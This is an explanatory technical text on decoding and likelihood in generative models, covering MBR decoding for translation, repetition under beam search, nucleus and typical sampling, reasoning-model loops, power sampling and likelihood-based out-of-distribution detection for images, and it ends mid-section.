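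In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that researchers had been judging translation systems by an output the systems almost never produce. They trained systems to translate between English and German, with 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and both Nepali and Sinhala, for which very little data exists. They then sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence at a temperature of 1, without excluding improbable words.

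Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8 and 33.3 per cent of test sentences had at least one among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. Even for the language pair with the highest rate, this is about 4 empty translations in 10,000 samples.

The output of beam search was often rare too, appearing among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the test sentences between English and German, and for 5 to 8 per cent for the other languages. For 47 per cent of the sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different. The distinct samples together accounted for 7 to 9 per cent of the total probability between English and German, and for less than 1 per cent for the other languages.

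On sentences held back from the training data, the samples had roughly the same lengths and word frequencies as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually too short. So the systems had learned a reasonable distribution despite their bad modes. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Yoshida's thesis points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because the most probable translation of a suitable length is usually good even though it also has very little probability.

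Sampling did not give the best translations either. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, single samples between English and German averaged 23.6 on the test set, far below the 37.1 of beam search. The gap was smaller for Nepali and Sinhala, where samples averaged 21.8 and beam search 24.3. Sampling avoids the empty sentence, but it picks each poor word with the probability that the model gives it.

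### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz therefore looked for a rule that uses many samples to choose one translation. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which dates from before neural translation, returns the candidate that is most similar on average to the other translations the model might have produced.

1. Draw S translations from the model.
2. Treat each sample as a candidate h, and measure its similarity u(h, y) to every sample y.
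3. Average the similarities for each candidate:

   score(h) = (1/S) × [u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_S)]

4. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a model translates a German sentence about a postponed meeting, and five samples give four different translations and, by bad luck, one empty sentence. We can define the similarity of two sentences as twice the number of words they share divided by their total word count, or 1 if they are identical.

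| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The meeting was postponed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B: The meeting was delayed | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.54 |
| C: The session was postponed | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.54 |
| D: The meeting has been postponed | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| E: (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Each candidate occurred once, so counting can't separate them. If the model gives the empty sentence, E, twice the probability of any other, a search for the mode returns E. MBR decoding returns A, because A shares most of its wording with each of B, C and D. E resembles only itself, so if it appeared once in 1,000 samples instead of once in five, it would score only 0.001.

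Choosing the mode is a special case of the same rule. If u is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for all others, the score estimates the candidate's own probability, and the best candidate is the mode. Searching for the mode therefore means treating a translation that differs by one word as no better than an empty one.

Eikema and Aziz applied minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR to measure similarity. Between English and German, MBR scored 34.4 on the test set, much better than single samples but below beam search. Between English and Nepali or Sinhala, it averaged 26.0 and beat beam search by 1.7 points. All of that gain came from translating out of English, and MBR did slightly worse than beam search when translating into English. Eikema and Aziz also used METEOR to evaluate the results, which probably favours MBR.

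The method has two weaknesses. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 1,000 samples require a million. The method also keeps errors that most samples share, although an odd sample does no harm. Yoshida's thesis notes that when texts are long enough for every sample to contain mistakes, the chosen one will too.

### Translation by large language models

The experiments described so far used networks built only for translation. The best systems are now mostly large language models, often with extra training on translation. Beam search remains common for translation, although conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it as suitable when output length is fairly predictable, as in translation.

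Beam search with a narrow beam still tends to produce better translations than a single sample. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared beam search, with a beam size of 5, to sampling at a temperature of 0.7 in TowerInstruct-7B, a language model specialised in translation. Beam search had an average quality score of 83.16 and sampling 81.15. Much of the difference came from translation into Czech, where sampling scored ten points lower. In the other directions listed, it scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower.

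Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tried beam sizes from 1 to 7. With NLLB-200, a dedicated translation network, translations into about half of 124 target languages were best with the widest beam. They also measured how much a wider beam raised the probability and quality of the output. The source language, the amount of text available in the target language and features such as its word order explained about half of the variation in the probability gain, but only 9 per cent of the variation in the quality gain. This suggests that a more probable translation is often not much better.

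The beams of 5 or 7 used in these studies are too narrow to show whether the exact mode of a large translation model is still empty. Yoshida and colleagues found empty modes in LLaMA language models that they tested on general instructions, so size alone has not removed them.

Training can make a model's probabilities match translation quality more closely. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, started with a Tower model that translated worse with a beam size of 5 than when a separate quality estimator picked the best of 10 samples. They collected several translations for each of about 2,000 English sentences, rated them automatically, and trained the model to increase the correlation between its log-likelihoods and these ratings. A beam size of 5 then did about as well as picking the best of 100 samples from the new model. In a human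 comparison of 200 English–Chinese translations, the new model won 106 times and lost 32 times.

After such training, a sentence's probability partly reflects how well it would be rated, as well as how often human translators would write it. This makes searching for probable outputs more sensible, but any mistakes in the rating system also affect the probabilities. Wu and colleagues found improvements on three automatic ratings, whichever one they used in training, so the gains were not merely an artefact of one rating.

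MBR decoding is also used with language models, usually on samples from a sharpened distribution. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses 50 samples per sentence and draws each word only from the most probable words that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use 256 samples from a dedicated translation network and exclude words with a probability below 2 per cent. Both methods reduce the improbable word choices that made Eikema and Aziz's single samples so poor, then use agreement among the samples to choose one.

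The number of samples needed varies from sentence to sentence. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 translations per sentence from three Qwen3 models and a Tower+ model. With the Tower+ model, about 60 per cent of sentences had reached at least 95 per cent of their possible improvement by 128 samples, while others kept improving. Sentences gained more from extra samples when the model was less certain of its next words. For the Tower+ model, the rank correlation between uncertainty and gain was 0.69 with MBR decoding and 0.43 when a separate quality estimator chose the translation. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues suggest that part of this difference arises because the automatic metric COMET both guided the MBR choice and judged the result.

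## Open-ended text and reasoning in language models

The opening of a news story has far more good continuations than a German sentence has good translations, so an empty or repetitive text can be the mode with even less probability than in translation. Searching for probable text ruins stories but often improves answers to mathematics problems.

### Repetition under beam search

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Under beam search, the continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes lapsed into repeating the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. With a beam size of 64 or more, the continuation was empty.

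They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model gave each token a probability of about one in 12 on average.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
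| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The beam search text is about 8.4 times more probable per token than human text, or about 10¹⁸⁴ times more probable over 200 tokens. So the search did succeed in finding highly probable text. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this gap is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep returning to less predictable, more informative words. If so, the mode is atypical of human text, and better models would not fix the problem.

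Repetition also makes further repetition more probable. For the vast majority of phrases tested, including random ones, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. At the average rate for human text, 200 more tokens lower the log-probability of a text by about 503 nats. Once repetition has raised the probability of each token to 0.99, 200 more tokens lower it by only 2 nats. A loop that is very improbable at the start can therefore end up far more probable than human text of the same length, if the text is long enough.

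Researchers disagree about where the feedback comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation. The first attributes the feedback to the training text. In a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and blocking some of the network's attention to repeated words during training helped show that the link was causal. The second attributes the feedback to circuits inside the trained network that copy earlier text. These may be two parts of one process, since repetition in the training text affects whether such circuits form.

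*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports internal features that become strongly active when a Qwen model repeats itself endlessly. Changing the features' activity changed how much the model repeated itself. But the same features were also active during normal repetition, so suppressing them in training could damage a useful ability.

### The unreliable tail

Sampling at a temperature of 1 almost never ended in a loop, but the text was often incoherent. One sample about stranded whales included a "umidauda migration", apparently of an invented bird. If GPT-2 had learned the true distribution, human text would look like another set of samples from it, with the same average perplexity. The samples had a perplexity of 22.73 and human text 12.38, which is a sign of approximation error.

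Holtzman and colleagues blame the poor quality of sampled text on the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that the model could choose at each step. Suppose that at every step 40,000 tokens make no sense and the model gives each a probability of one in four million. Their combined probability is 1 per cent, so about 87 per cent of 200-token samples contain at least one of them. That token then becomes part of the context and can make later predictions worse. Because the probability is spread thinly over many tokens, it harms sampling but not the mode.

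One remedy, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. But the number of sensible tokens varies. There are hundreds after "My favourite animal is the" and very few after "The United States of". Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, adapts to this. It keeps the smallest set V of most probable tokens for which

sum over x in V of p(x | context) ≥ 0.95

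and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The threshold of 0.95 is adjustable. On a measure that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities, where higher is better, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offer a theoretical reason why such methods work. They prove that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that the remaining tokens have a true probability above zero. However, this also discards good but unusual tokens. If a sampler discarded tokens holding 5 per cent of the probability at every step, only about one in 28,000 texts of 200 tokens sampled from the full distribution would contain no discarded token.

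### Locally typical sampling

Nucleus sampling always keeps the most probable token. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, argue that this token can be a poor choice because it conveys too little information. Research on human language suggests that speakers avoid words that are either too predictable or too surprising. Meister and colleagues therefore compare each token's information content, −log p, with the average for that position, which is the entropy H of the next-token distribution:

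distance(y) = |−log p(y | context) − H|

The sampler adds tokens to a set in order of this distance, smallest first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold τ. It then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1 and samples the next token from the set.

Suppose one word has a probability of 40 per cent and 60 others have 1 per cent each. The entropy is 3.13 nats. The common word carries 0.92 nats of information, which is 2.21 below the entropy, while each rare word carries 4.61, which is 1.48 above it. With τ = 0.5, the sampler keeps 50 of the rare words and excludes the most probable word. Nucleus sampling with the same threshold would keep the common word and ten rare ones.

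Despite the name, the method does not always produce members of the typical set. For the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, heads carries 0.74 bits of information and tails 1.32, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. Heads is closer to the entropy than tails is, so with τ = 0.5 the sampler picks heads every time and returns the atypical all-heads sequence. Meister and colleagues note that the two kinds of typicality have no strong theoretical relationship in general. They justify the method by how people use language, and they found that the information content of words in human text tended to lie near the entropy.

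In practice the advantage was small. When GPT-2 models wrote stories, the average human rating for every sampling method was between 4.09 and 4.15, compared with 4.12 for human-written stories. On a measure of repetition, locally typical sampling scored 0.30 or 0.31, depending on τ, and human text scored 0.28. Nucleus sampling scored 0.35 with a threshold of 0.9, but 0.30 with a threshold of 0.95.

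### The exact modes of LLaMA models

Beam search can miss the most probable text. Yoshida and colleagues applied exact search, described in the section on translation, to LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. The model's most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions.

Alpaca and Guanaco are derived from LLaMA-7B, which had no special training to follow instructions. Both were trained to do so on examples that always contained a full response, yet their most probable response (the mode) was empty for 16 and 7.7 per cent of the instructions, respectively. Some of the non-empty modes were also bad. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for "no output" in 46 cases, Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction, and LLaMA's often repeated the instruction.

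This pattern fits the explanation based on the number of acceptable outputs. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco mostly had empty modes for open-ended requests. As in translation, the mode was empty more often when the expected answer was longer, even though an empty response was no more probable than when the expected answer was short.

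Yoshida and colleagues argue that language models have good modes beneath the bad ones. They look for these by searching for the most probable output that satisfies some condition, such as a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about bombings in Thailand, their translation model's most probable output was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. Its most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60, so the empty output was only about five times as probable. They found similar results with a GPT-2 model trained on short stories. Its mode was empty for 28.7 per cent of inputs, but its most probable outputs of a given length were fluent when that length was long enough.

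Exact search at a fixed length was too slow for LLaMA or for texts of more than 12 tokens, so there they used a modified beam search. A classifier estimates from a partial text whether the finished text will be acceptable, and its estimate enters the score:

score = log p(text so far) + log P(acceptable | text so far)

If the classifier is accurate, then by Bayes' rule this ranks partial texts in the same way as a beam search on the distribution of acceptable texts. With LLaMA-7B, human raters preferred the new responses in 55 per cent of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5 per cent.

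This result is weaker evidence than the exact searches. The classifier learned from the ratings of a reward model, which scores the quality of responses, and 82.4 per cent of its training examples counted as unacceptable. It therefore selected for quality as well as screening out empty and repetitive texts. Modes of 12 tokens also cannot settle the disagreement with Holtzman and colleagues, who found loops in texts of up to 200 tokens. If human writing avoids predictability by its nature, the most probable text will still be dull however many kinds of faulty text are removed.

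### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before answering, so they have more opportunity to fall into repetition. For its 2025 model R1, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". This range is meant to avoid both the loops of greedy search and the unreliable tail. DeepSeek lists two changes to its usage advice for the updated version, R1-0528, and neither concerns temperature.

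Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. They tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if it repeated a 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 per cent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 per cent.

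OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student model trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of its greedy responses, while its teacher looped in 4 per cent. A perfect copy would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that approximation error is a key cause of looping. The student also looped more often on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent).

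To see how such errors lead to loops, they trained small networks to find their way through a maze. From a start point, one step leads to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, each step moves towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 and returns to the start with a probability of 0.3. The network receives a list of all the connections, but learning to work out the right path from it is very hard. A network that can't identify the right path divides the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding moves back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained network reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of greedy attempts, although picking a path at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

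This loop is not the mode, because with the probabilities just given, each round trip multiplies the walk's probability by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A walk that makes ten round trips before taking a path is therefore about six million times less probable than one that takes the same path immediately. The loop results from choosing the most probable step each time, combined with the network's failure to learn the right path.

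Raising the temperature stops the network from looping but does not teach it what it hasn't learned. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes took wrong paths, the network reached the goal 72 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Loops can also arise from much smaller errors. In another version, the training walks followed one of the five paths at random and went back to the start after a wrong one. The network gave the paths close to equal probabilities, but the same path tended to get the highest probability on each visit. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to paths that had already failed, and reached the goal 44 per cent of the time. Sampling raised this to about 99 per cent. Training on walks that favoured untried paths eliminated the greedy loops.

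Once a loop has started, the probability that the model will continue it tends to grow. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first maze by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. As the network repeated itself, the probability of another return to the start rose towards 1. This need not be an error, because a perfect predictor that had seen six round trips would use Bayes' rule to assign a 92 per cent probability to the walk being one of the endless loops. Such a loop can also become the mode in a task with many good answers, because its total probability is one in 1,000 however long it runs. In real reasoning models, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the most recent tokens rises abnormally once they consist of repeated text, which makes further repetition more likely.

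### Questions with one right answer

Low temperatures still help on many problems. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised the models' accuracy from 49.6 to 69.0, 49.8 to 62.8 and 40.0 to 47.8 per cent. Variety has little value when only the final answer counts, and a long solution gives a sampler many chances to pick a wrong token that could spoil that answer.

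Karan and Du wanted to sharpen the distribution over whole responses instead of over each next token. They raise the probability of every complete response to a power α greater than 1:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Lowering the temperature to 1/α seems to do the same thing, but the two methods weigh a possible next token differently:

- Sharpening whole responses: the sum of p(x)^α over all responses x that continue from that token.
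- Lowering the temperature: (the sum of p(x) over the same responses)^α.

The earlier example with "The" and "Yes" shows how lowering the temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over whole sentences. "The" has a probability of 60 per cent, divided equally among ten sentences, and "Yes" has 40 per cent and leads to one sentence. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives "The" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and "Yes" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so 69 per cent of samples start with "The". Sharpening whole sentences gives "The" a weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and leaves "Yes" at 0.16, so 82 per cent of samples start with "Yes". Only sharpening whole sentences leads to the mode as α grows.

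Karan and Du think this is useful in reasoning because it avoids steps that look promising but lead only to many improbable continuations. Since Z is a sum over all possible responses, nobody can compute it. They therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so Z cancels:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
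3. Let x be the old text, x′ the new one, and q(x → x′) the probability of proposing x′ from x. Accept the new text with a probability of

   min(1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x′ → x)/q(x → x′))

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The ratio of the q terms corrects for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. With enough repetitions, the accepted texts would follow p_α exactly. Karan and Du used α = 4, which worked best on MATH500, and obtained these results with the Qwen2.5-7B model:

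| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Sampling aimed at p⁴ | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |

HumanEval consists of programming tasks, GPQA of graduate-level science questions and AlpacaEval 2.0 of general requests. The last row is for a version of the model trained with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. Without any training, the new method came close to this version on mathematics and beat it on programming. Lowering the temperature accounts for about two thirds of the new method's gain over plain sampling on mathematics and programming, but it made responses to general requests worse. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature was slightly better than the new method on general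 requests.

The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH500 solution. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another method that targets the same distribution and is 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy. The faster method generates many texts in parallel, periodically duplicating those with high weights and dropping others.

### What happens when the sharpening succeeds

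It is surprising that these methods do not return empty responses, because p⁴ is almost as vulnerable to junk as the mode is. Suppose a question has N equally probable good responses and one junk response with a small probability c. After raising every probability to the power α, the good responses have a combined weight of about N × N^(−α), and the junk has a weight of c^α. The junk outweighs all the good responses together once

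c > N^(−(α − 1)/α)

With 2¹⁰⁰ good responses and α = 4, this threshold is 2⁻⁷⁵, about 3 × 10⁻²³. Under plain sampling, the junk would have to hold half the total probability.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, explain that the junk does not appear because the samplers do not run long enough to reach p_α. Karan and Du's method compares texts whose log-probabilities differ by tens of nats, so with α = 4 it accepts nearly every more probable text, rejects nearly every less probable one, and soon gets stuck. In Power-SMC, the 64 texts in the final population descended from only 6 distinct beginnings. Both methods are in effect a limited search for probable text among responses that the model would plausibly write.

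To test this, Talwar and colleagues wrote a much simpler search. It generates 16 responses in parallel at a temperature of 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B, the search solved 70.0 per cent of MATH500, compared with 70.6 per cent for Power-SMC. The gap was larger on GPQA, where the search scored 29.7 per cent and Power-SMC scored 31.9 per cent.

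They also trained models to reproduce p⁴ directly, which came much closer to the target than the samplers did. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses. The instruction-tuned version did not, and its accuracy rose to 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA, compared with 75.4 and 35.1 per cent at low temperature. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model better at producing responses of a suitable length. Sharpening can therefore help when a model already gives little probability to very short, useless responses, but the benefit was not general. The directly trained Phi-3.5-mini did worse on MATH500 than Power-SMC did with the same model.

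On harder problems, even the incomplete sharpening of Karan and Du's method can bring back repetition. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, the method solved 13.8 per cent, about the same as greedy decoding (13.3) and more than sampling at a temperature of 0.6 (9.6). On 90 older problems, it solved 10.0 per cent, the same as sampling and slightly less than greedy decoding (11.1). More of its responses ended in repetition than with sampling (13.1 per cent against 6.7), and more had no final answer (22.4 per cent against 12.2).

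## Ranking images by likelihood

A generative model can also assign a density to existing images. Unlike maximising the density, this doesn't select for the model's largest errors, yet models often give plain images a higher density than the photographs they were trained on. Researchers noticed this because they hoped to use likelihood as a safety check. Since the 1990s, some have proposed training a density model on a system's usual inputs and rejecting any new input with a low density.

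### House numbers above photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a normalising flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. They also trained a Glow model on greyscale pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The table gives bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density.

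| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.07 bits per dimension makes the density at an average house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than at an average photograph. The whole distribution of log-likelihoods was shifted, so a few outliers can't explain the gap. Models trained on faces or on ImageNet photographs also gave house numbers a higher density than their own kind of image, but a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

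The ranking was the same for PixelCNN, which is an autoregressive model, and for a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short random code. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

However, Nalisnick and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on typicality that samples from the model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers. Images like house numbers must therefore occupy so little volume that their total probability is negligible, despite the high density the model assigns them.

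### Pixel variance and typicality

The 2018 paper offers an explanation based on pixel variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average image, but house numbers vary less around it, by 11 to 21 per cent depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density near the average image by a quadratic curve. In simplified form, the difference between the two collections' average log densities is then

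½ × sum over pixels of [curvature × (variance in SVHN − variance in CIFAR-10)]

They worked this out for a version of Glow that stretches volume equally for every image. The curvature of its log density is negative, because the log density falls away from the centre. The difference in variance is also negative, because the house-number images have lower variance than the other collection. The product of the two is positive, so the house numbers get the higher density whatever the network's exact parameters. As this predicts, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections.

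This resembles the high-dimensional Gaussian, whose densest point is at the centre although all its samples lie in a distant shell. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed rejecting images whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. For a batch of M images, their test computes

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|

and estimates the entropy H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. To set a threshold, it repeatedly draws batches of M held-out images of the familiar kind and finds the value that 99 per cent of them stay below.

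With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while falsely flagging about 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 batches. But it can't detect unfamiliar images whose density is close to the average for the training data. Glow trained on faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same range of likelihoods, so even large batches did not help. The result also depends on the model. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1 per cent of batches of 25 pictures of letters, but with a variational autoencoder trained on the same data, it flagged 99 per cent of pairs.

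Approximation error can also undermine the typicality test. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) fitted five models to samples from a mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions. The models had the same form as the true distribution, but each used only about 12 of its 20 components and so placed too much density in the gaps between the true clusters. Nearly all genuine samples were typical under the learned models, but only about 40 per cent of the learned models' samples were typical under the true distribution. Sampling doesn't avoid the error in this case, because the error affects a large share of the probability.

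### Image complexity and entropy

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, compared the likelihoods that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to 12 collections of images. Images of uniform colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing on black backgrounds, and then house numbers. Faces, more varied photographs and traffic signs ranked below CIFAR-10 itself, and random noise ranked far below them.

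To vary complexity alone, they averaged random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. They also measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across all the collections, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 for models trained on images of clothing.

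Serrà and colleagues then subtracted the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high value of S means that a general-purpose compressor compresses the image better than the model does, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Glow's likelihood alone ranked a random house number as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for S. Using the ordinary PNG format as the compressor reduced this to 79 per cent. The correction was also much less effective for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-10. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly influences likelihood in diffusion models, and proposes a similar correction.

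One reason for the link with complexity applies even to a perfect model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihood of images drawn from any distribution Q:

average log p(x) = −KL(Q, model) − H(Q)

The KL term lowers the average log-likelihood of images that differ from the training data, but the entropy term raises it for images that vary little among themselves. Suppose the model is an exact standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and Q is a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The KL divergence is 318 nats, and Q's entropy is 693 nats lower than the model's. Points from Q therefore have, on average, a log density 375 nats higher than the model's own samples. The entropy term cancels in a ratio of two models' densities. This may explain why S works, since a compressor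 is in effect a second model.

Yet entropy can't be the whole explanation if photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers do not overlap at all. A perfect model of the animal photographs would then give every house number zero density, whatever its entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that approximation error may be part of the cause. They also describe work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues on inductive biases, the tendencies that come from a network's design. According to this work, flows learn mostly generic features, such as how a pixel relates to its neighbours. House numbers share these features with other photographs, and their smooth surfaces make each pixel easy to predict.

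### A perfect density in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to the whole idea of treating density as a measure of familiarity. A change of coordinates alters a density, and they prove that it can produce any ranking one likes. Choose a positive function s(x) that gives each image the desired density and never comes arbitrarily close to zero. Leave every coordinate of the image as it is except the last, x_D, and replace that with

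z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

with t running from 0 to x_D. This stretches space by a factor of p/s at each point. Dividing the old density p by the stretch leaves exactly s. The new description contains the same information, yet it can give house numbers a higher or a lower density than photographs, even though only one of its 3,072 coordinates is different.

Testing for typicality does not avoid the problem, because every point is equally typical in coordinates that make the density uniform. Requiring a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help either. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution the same. A point near the centre of the Gaussian can therefore swap positions with one far out. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate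 Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which such changes make common detection methods fail.

Ordinary pixel values can also cause problems. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them in shades of black. About one in 1,000 was white, and one in 10,000 was a particular dark grey. A viewer notices the white pixels immediately, but a density test would miss them because the blacks were spread over a volume 1,000 times larger, giving black and white the same density. The test would flag only the dark grey pixels, which are almost invisible among the black ones.

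This argument shows that the ranking depends partly on the pixel scale, but it doesn't explain why house numbers ranked highest in the 2018 experiment. All the models there used the same scale, and the theorem doesn't imply that plain images should rank first on it. As Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, the construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, although the choice of categories can have a similar effect. They favour ratios of densities, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But a ratio requires a second distribution, and therefore an explicit assumption about what unfamiliar images look like.

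### The same ranking from very different networks

In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the images within a single collection, the CIFAR-10 test set, by density under six networks and found a preference for plain images. Four of the networks were generative models: Glow and the autoregressive models PixelCNN++ and iGPT, all trained on CIFAR-10, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The other two, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, turn images into lists of features for other tasks and do not generate images.

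Autoregressive models give a likelihood directly. For networks that output features, Lu and colleagues extended the formula for flows:

log p̂(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + sum of log σᵢ(x)

Here f(x) is the list of features, p₀ is a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and the σᵢ measure how much the network stretches small changes to the image in different directions. The result is not guaranteed to add up to one, as a proper density must, so the study compares only rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

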